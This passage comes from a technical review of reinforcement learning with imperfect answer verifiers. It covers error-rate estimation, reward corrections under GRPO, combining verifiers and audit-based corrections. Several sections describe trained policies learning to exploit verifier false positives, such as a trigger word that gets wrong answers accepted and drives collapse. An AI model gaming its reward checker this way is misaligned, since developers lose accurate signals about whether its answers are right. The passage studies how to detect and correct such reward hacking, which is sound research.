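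The formula also counts every accepted answer as correct. Cai and colleagues state this assumption, which is reasonable for a strict rule-based checker. But if half of the 400 accepted answers were wrong, the true FNR would be 100/300, or 33%. If a policy learns to get more wrong answers accepted, they enlarge the denominator and lower the estimated FNR, so the verifier seems to be improving.

Rechecking rejected answers can't measure the FPR, because every false positive is among the accepted answers. In the example, the checker rejected 524 wrong answers, but the FPR also depends on how many of the 400 accepted answers are wrong. If none are, the FPR is 0. If 200 are, it is 200/724, or 28%. TinyV would receive the same rejected answers and return the same verdicts in both cases.

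Estimating the FPR therefore requires labels for accepted answers too. The developer can sample suspicious answers more often, as long as the selection is random, each answer's chance of selection is known, and each answer's contribution to the estimate is divided by that chance. The next section covers how Moya and colleagues use this kind of weighting to correct training.

For example, suppose the verifier has accepted 5,000 answers since the last check, and 200 of them begin with a phrase that has recently become common. The developer labels 50 of those 200 answers (25%) and finds 40 wrong, then labels 48 of the other 4,800 (1%) and finds 2 wrong. The estimated number of false positives is 40/0.25 + 2/0.01, or 360, which gives a precision of about 93%. This takes 98 labels. A simple random sample of that size would contain only about four answers with the phrase, too few to show that most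 such answers are wrong.

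## Training with a verifier known to err

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can allow for them in the policy update with almost no extra computation. This adjustment adds no information about which answers are right, so it can't undo errors that favour particular wrong answers. Correcting those errors requires better verdicts, from a second verifier or from occasional use of a more reliable one.

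### Two corrections for random errors

Cai and colleagues derive two corrections in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. Both assume that errors are random and that J is above zero. The backward correction uses the corrected reward from *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*:

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

With an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20%, J is 0.7, so an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of +1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Right answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. When J is small, the corrected rewards become extreme. With an FPR of 40% and an FNR of 50%, they are +6 and −4.

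The forward correction leaves the reward alone and sets how strongly each answer counts in the update:

- accepted answers: FNR
- rejected answers: −(1 − FNR)

In the first example, these weights are +0.2 for accepted answers and −0.8 for rejected ones. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 20%, so their average weight is zero. The average weight for wrong answers is −0.7, which is −J. Because the probabilities sum to 1, making wrong answers less likely makes right ones more likely, and the average update is J times what it would be with an error-free verifier.

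The forward correction doesn't require the FPR, which is often harder to estimate than the FNR. The average update doesn't depend on the FNR either, because the weight is the reward minus recall, and subtracting the same constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. They say the FNR estimate matters only because real training uses finite batches, clipping and a KL penalty.

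### Why standardizing cancels them

Both corrections only shift or rescale every reward by the same amount, so they leave GRPO's standardized advantages unchanged. In the first section's example, where the verifier accepts 2 of 8 rollouts, dividing the rewards by a J of 0.7 increases an accepted answer's distance from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so its advantage stays at 1.73.

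The correction therefore has an effect only if training applies it after standardizing or drops the standardization. Cai and colleagues drop the standardization. For the backward correction, they subtract the average corrected reward of the other rollouts in the group and divide by a fixed or slowly changing number. For the forward correction, they use the weights directly, without subtracting a group mean.

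El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward correction in Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For standard GRPO, they divide the corrected rewards by an estimate of the standard deviation that the true rewards would have. Its square is

variance of corrected rewards − [m × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − m) × FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

where m is the group's mean corrected reward. If 40% of answers are right and the group is very large, the error rates above give 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24, which is the true variance, 0.4 × 0.6.

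This estimate is unreliable for small groups. If the verifier accepts 7 of 8 rollouts, the formula gives a variance of about −0.09, which is impossible. El Mansouri and colleagues replace such values with a small positive minimum. If that minimum is too small, the single rejected rollout gets a very large negative advantage.

### More than a change of learning rate?

Egashira and colleagues remark that the correction proposed by Cai and colleagues effectively changes the learning rate. They did not test this, but the algebra supports it for the backward correction. Subtracting the group average cancels the FPR and leaves only the division by J, so every advantage grows by the same factor, 1/J. With a KL penalty, the correction is equivalent to raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/J and multiplying the penalty's weight by J.

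Enlarging the updates restores their average size but increases their random variation by the same factor. A corrected run should therefore regain some, but not all, of the performance lost to slow learning or to the KL penalty. The table shows the accuracy El Mansouri and colleagues report for Dr. GRPO on school-level word problems (GSM8K), harder mathematics problems (MATH) and programming problems (APPS).

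| Verifier | Policy and task | Clean rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, J = 0.7 | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Random errors, J = 0.7 | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Random errors, J = 0.1 | Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Random errors, J = 0.3 | Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, J = 0.59 | Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | Not given | 52.5% | 59.2% |
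| RM-Mistral-7B, J = 0.24 | Qwen3-0.6B, APPS | Not given | 9.0% | 10.5% |

The correction helped in every row. At a J of 0.1 it made the advantages ten times as large but recovered less than a third of the lost performance. In the second row, the corrected run unexpectedly beat the clean one by more than 5 points. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Simpler explanations are that this model did better with larger updates or that results vary a lot between runs. Training the clean run with its rewards divided by 0.7 would help to separate these explanations.

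Their experiments with standard GRPO suggest that chance variation between runs is large. In one condition, they corrected the rewards and then divided by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards, which by their own argument should be equivalent to no correction. With one reward model, accuracy was 72.8% in this condition and 76.5% without correction, a gap of 3.7 points. The full correction reached 79.1%, a gain of 2.7 points over no correction. They read the 72.8% score as proof that both parts of the correction are necessary, but it also shows that a 2.7-point gain in a single comparison is weak evidence of an improvement.

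The results of Cai and colleagues are harder to explain as a change of learning rate. They trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with a real rule-based checker and took its false negative rate from TinyV's rechecks. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, models trained with the forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than those trained on the checker's uncorrected rewards. With eight attempts per problem, two of the models scored higher with the correction and the other two scored slightly lower.

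Artificial verifier errors sometimes left the uncorrected policy worse than it began. In one test, the FPR was 20% and the FNR was 5% or 45%, depending on the answer's format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 20.3% and fell to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. In another test, Llama-3.2-3B's score on a general science benchmark fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after uncorrected training at a J of 0.7, while both corrections preserved it. Slower learning alone can't explain these drops, because it would have left the models closer to their starting scores.

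The corrected runs also dropped GRPO's standardization, so the corrections may not be what prevented that damage. Their optimizer, AdamW, also rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which largely cancels a constant factor such as 1/J. The KL penalty's weight was only 0.001, so changing the balance between reward and penalty should have mattered little too. A run with uncorrected rewards and no standardization would show how much of the gain came from the correction itself.

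The forward correction also changes more than the step size. If the verifier rejects all eight rollouts, GRPO makes no update, but with an FNR of 20% the forward correction gives every rollout a weight of −0.8. The effects of these weights cancel on average, though not within any one batch. Cai and colleagues found that the forward correction's results hardly changed when they gave it a wrong FNR, as expected from the algebra. The backward correction did worse when they overstated the error rates, which makes the updates too large.

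Egashira and colleagues' description is therefore accurate for the backward correction's average update, but it does not explain all the reported gains. Those gains are real differences between training recipes, but the experiments do not show that they came from knowing the error rates.

### Errors that a correction leaves in place

Corrections did not make up for the wrong answer keys in Zhu and Kang's experiments. J is zero or negative on tasks with a wrong key, so dividing by the average J only strengthens the push towards the key's wrong answer. Estimating J separately for each task would reveal the problem, but a developer with the labels to do that could simply fix the key.

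None of the studies described here tested these corrections on exploitable errors, and there is little reason to expect them to work. Both corrections depend only on the verdict, so they still treat accepted wrong answers and accepted right answers in the same group identically. Cai and colleagues show that when errors depend on an answer's style, the corrected update remains biased. The size of the bias depends on how closely the verifier's mistakes are linked to features that the policy can make more or less common. In their format test, only false negatives had such a link, since the FPR was the same for every format.

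### Combining two verifiers

A second verifier can add information if it makes different mistakes. Suppose verifier A accepts 5% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, while B accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent among right answers and among wrong answers.

If an answer must pass both verifiers, the FPR is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Recall is 90% × 95%, or 85.5%, so the FNR rises to 14.5%. If B instead rechecks A's rejections and can overturn them, a right answer fails only when both reject it. The FNR falls to 0.5%, but a wrong answer has two chances to pass, so the FPR rises to 14.5%.

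J is 0.85 in every case. The table also gives precision when 5% of answers are right and the average advantage gap between right and wrong answers in groups of eight.

| Verifier | FPR | FNR | Precision, 5% right | Gap, 5% right | Gap, 95% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 5% | 10% | 49% | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| B alone | 10% | 5% | 33% | 1.89 | 2.00 |
| Both must accept | 0.5% | 14.5% | 90% | 2.11 | 1.81 |
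| B rechecks A's rejections | 14.5% | 0.5% | 27% | 1.81 | 2.11 |

Requiring both verifiers to accept an answer helps much less if they share mistakes. With a correlation of 0.39, the average that Kohli found among nine language model judges, both would accept about 3% of wrong answers, six times as many as if they were independent. Precision would then be about 60% instead of 90%. If B accepts everything that A accepts, requiring both gives the same result as using A alone.

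Training can also create shared mistakes that an audit didn't find. When both verifiers must accept an answer, a wrong answer is rewarded only if it fools both, and the policy will tend to find such answers if they exist. When one verifier rechecks the other's rejections, a wrong answer is rewarded if it fools either one.

In Huang and colleagues' hybrid, described earlier, a judge rechecked whatever the rules rejected. The hybrid beat rules alone by 2.3 points with an off-the-shelf judge, but a fine-tuned judge made an error that the policy could exploit.

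The hybrid uses less compute than sending every answer to the judge, because the judge grades only the answers the rules reject. The compute needed falls as the policy improves and the rules accept more answers. In a batch of 8,192 answers, the judge would grade 4,096 if the rules accept half and about 1,640 if they accept 80%. The hybrid still needs substantial compute when the judge writes out its reasoning for each answer.

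A version of Cai and colleagues' method that uses less compute rechecks only a tenth of rejections. When the rechecks were used only to overturn rejections, without the forward correction, three of the four models scored 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than with rules alone, and the other scored 0.4 points higher. Rechecking a tenth of rejections can remove at most a tenth of the false negatives, so an FNR of 20% would fall only to 18%. If TinyV accepted any wrong answers, they could easily have outweighed this small benefit.

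### Using a better verifier some of the time

It may be practical to check a small share of answers with a perfect or near-perfect verifier. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their decimal sums by replacing the faulty verifier with a correct one (the oracle) at regular intervals during training.

When training with the faulty verifier alone had plateaued, using the oracle at one step in ten was mostly enough to keep performance improving, though with a delay. In a run of 500 steps with 256 answers each, that would take 12,800 oracle verdicts. When the faulty verifier rewarded the word "python", using the oracle at one step in ten only slowed the collapse slightly. Preventing the collapse required the oracle at every second step, which would take 64,000 verdicts in the same run.

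In most cases the policy kept the trigger and the FPR still rose to 1. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so its steps produced no advantages and the policy learned only from the oracle's steps. Learning from the oracle works in a plateau because many answers are still right and can be reinforced. After a collapse, almost every group contains only wrong answers, so the oracle rejects them all and GRPO makes no update. The oracle steps therefore have to begin before the policy loses the ability to solve the task.

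Mixing the oracle's verdicts into every step may work better than alternating between the oracle and the faulty verifier. As described earlier, the trigger "python" no longer caused a full collapse when the verifier accepted wrong answers containing it only 80% or 50% of the time. Those runs are equivalent to having an oracle recheck a random 20% or 50% of accepted answers and reject the wrong ones. Right answers then have an advantage over wrong answers with the trigger at every step, not only at the steps the oracle marks. Egashira and colleagues did not present these runs as a remedy or compare them with alternation at equal cost.

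### Steering the update with audits

Moya and colleagues use a more elaborate method, which they call projected audit correction. An audit reveals whether an accepted answer is really right. From the audited errors, the method estimates the error gradient, which is the direction in which the probability of accepted wrong answers rises fastest. It then removes the part of this gradient that lies along the reward gradient, and subtracts what remains from the update:

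corrected update = reward gradient − λ × (remaining part of the error gradient)

λ sets the strength of the correction. Removing the shared part means that the correction does not change how fast the acceptance rate is growing at that moment. If the verifier accepts every right answer, any probability the correction takes from accepted errors must therefore go to right answers.

For example, suppose a policy has two parameters, a reward gradient of (1, 0) and an error gradient of (0.6, 0.8). Without correction, acceptance grows at a rate of 1, with accepted errors growing at 0.6 and accepted right answers at 0.4. The part of the error gradient perpendicular to the reward gradient is (0, 0.8). Subtracting it with λ = 1 changes the update to (1, −0.8). Acceptance still grows at 1, but accepted errors now shrink at 0.04 and accepted right answers grow at 1.04.

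Theorem 5.1 states when this works. The probability of accepted errors falls, and that of right answers rises, whenever

λ × (length of the remaining part)² > error gradient · reward gradient

In the example, 0.64λ must exceed 0.6, so λ must be above about 0.94. With a weaker correction, errors can still become a smaller share of accepted answers while their number grows.

The theorem's second part limits that share, h, over a stretch of training:

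h at time t ≤ e^(−λκt) × h at the start + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

D is an upper limit on how strongly the verifier's reward favours accepted errors over correct answers. κ is a lower limit on the correction's effectiveness relative to h. If h starts at 50%, D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, the bound falls towards 10%. If λ were doubled, the bound would fall towards 5% instead.

This guarantee assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy can produce, the correction stays effective throughout training, training follows exact gradients, and the verifier accepts every right answer. Moya and colleagues explain that partial audits can be enough if correcting the audited errors also reduces the others. When audits are random, dividing each audited error's contribution by its probability of being audited gives the right error gradient on average, but rare audits make individual estimates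 noisy.

They tested the method on the digit-replacement task described earlier, where only 2.2% of test answers were correct after ordinary GRPO training. The share rose to 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and to 95.2% when a random quarter of them were audited.

The result from auditing a quarter of accepted answers is more informative than the result from auditing all of them, since a developer who could audit every accepted answer could set the reward of each error to 0. The task was also favourable to the method. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained the model on right answers as well as on errors, and the errors mostly came from copying a hint, so a few audited errors resembled the rest. The audits were also free of mistakes. In a run of 500 steps with 256 answers each, auditing a quarter of accepted answers would mean labelling up to 32,000, which is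 practical for a slower program or a stronger model but rarely for people.

### Choosing between precision and J

Plesner and colleagues advise developers to favour precision, while Rad and colleagues recommend maximizing J. These recommendations can conflict. Verifier B from the example above has a J of 0.85, while a stricter verifier that accepts 0.5% of wrong answers and rejects 40% of right ones has a J of about 0.60. But when 5% of answers are right, B's precision is 33% and the stricter verifier's is 86%.

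If the errors are random, J is the better guide for groups of ordinary size. In groups of eight, the average advantage gap on these hard tasks is 1.89 with B and 1.50 with the strict verifier, even though two thirds of the answers B accepts are wrong. Those wrong answers share no pattern that training could reinforce, and B accepts more of the rare right ones. In very large groups, the strict verifier produces the larger gap, 3.25 compared with 2.43 for B, because nearly every group contains a right answer that the strict verifier accepts.

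Plesner and colleagues' advice suits verifier errors that the policy can learn to trigger or avoid. False positives that the policy can exploit become more common during training, while systematic false negatives that it can avoid may only delay learning. Their own evidence for the advice is thin, coming mainly from one run with each of two model-based verifiers. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments support it better, because false positives caused every plateau and collapse in them.

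Favouring precision has two limits. Recall still has to be high enough on every kind of task for the policy to earn its first rewards. Precision measured before training can also be misleading, like J, since Egashira and colleagues' one-sided near misses improved both measures but led to worse policies.
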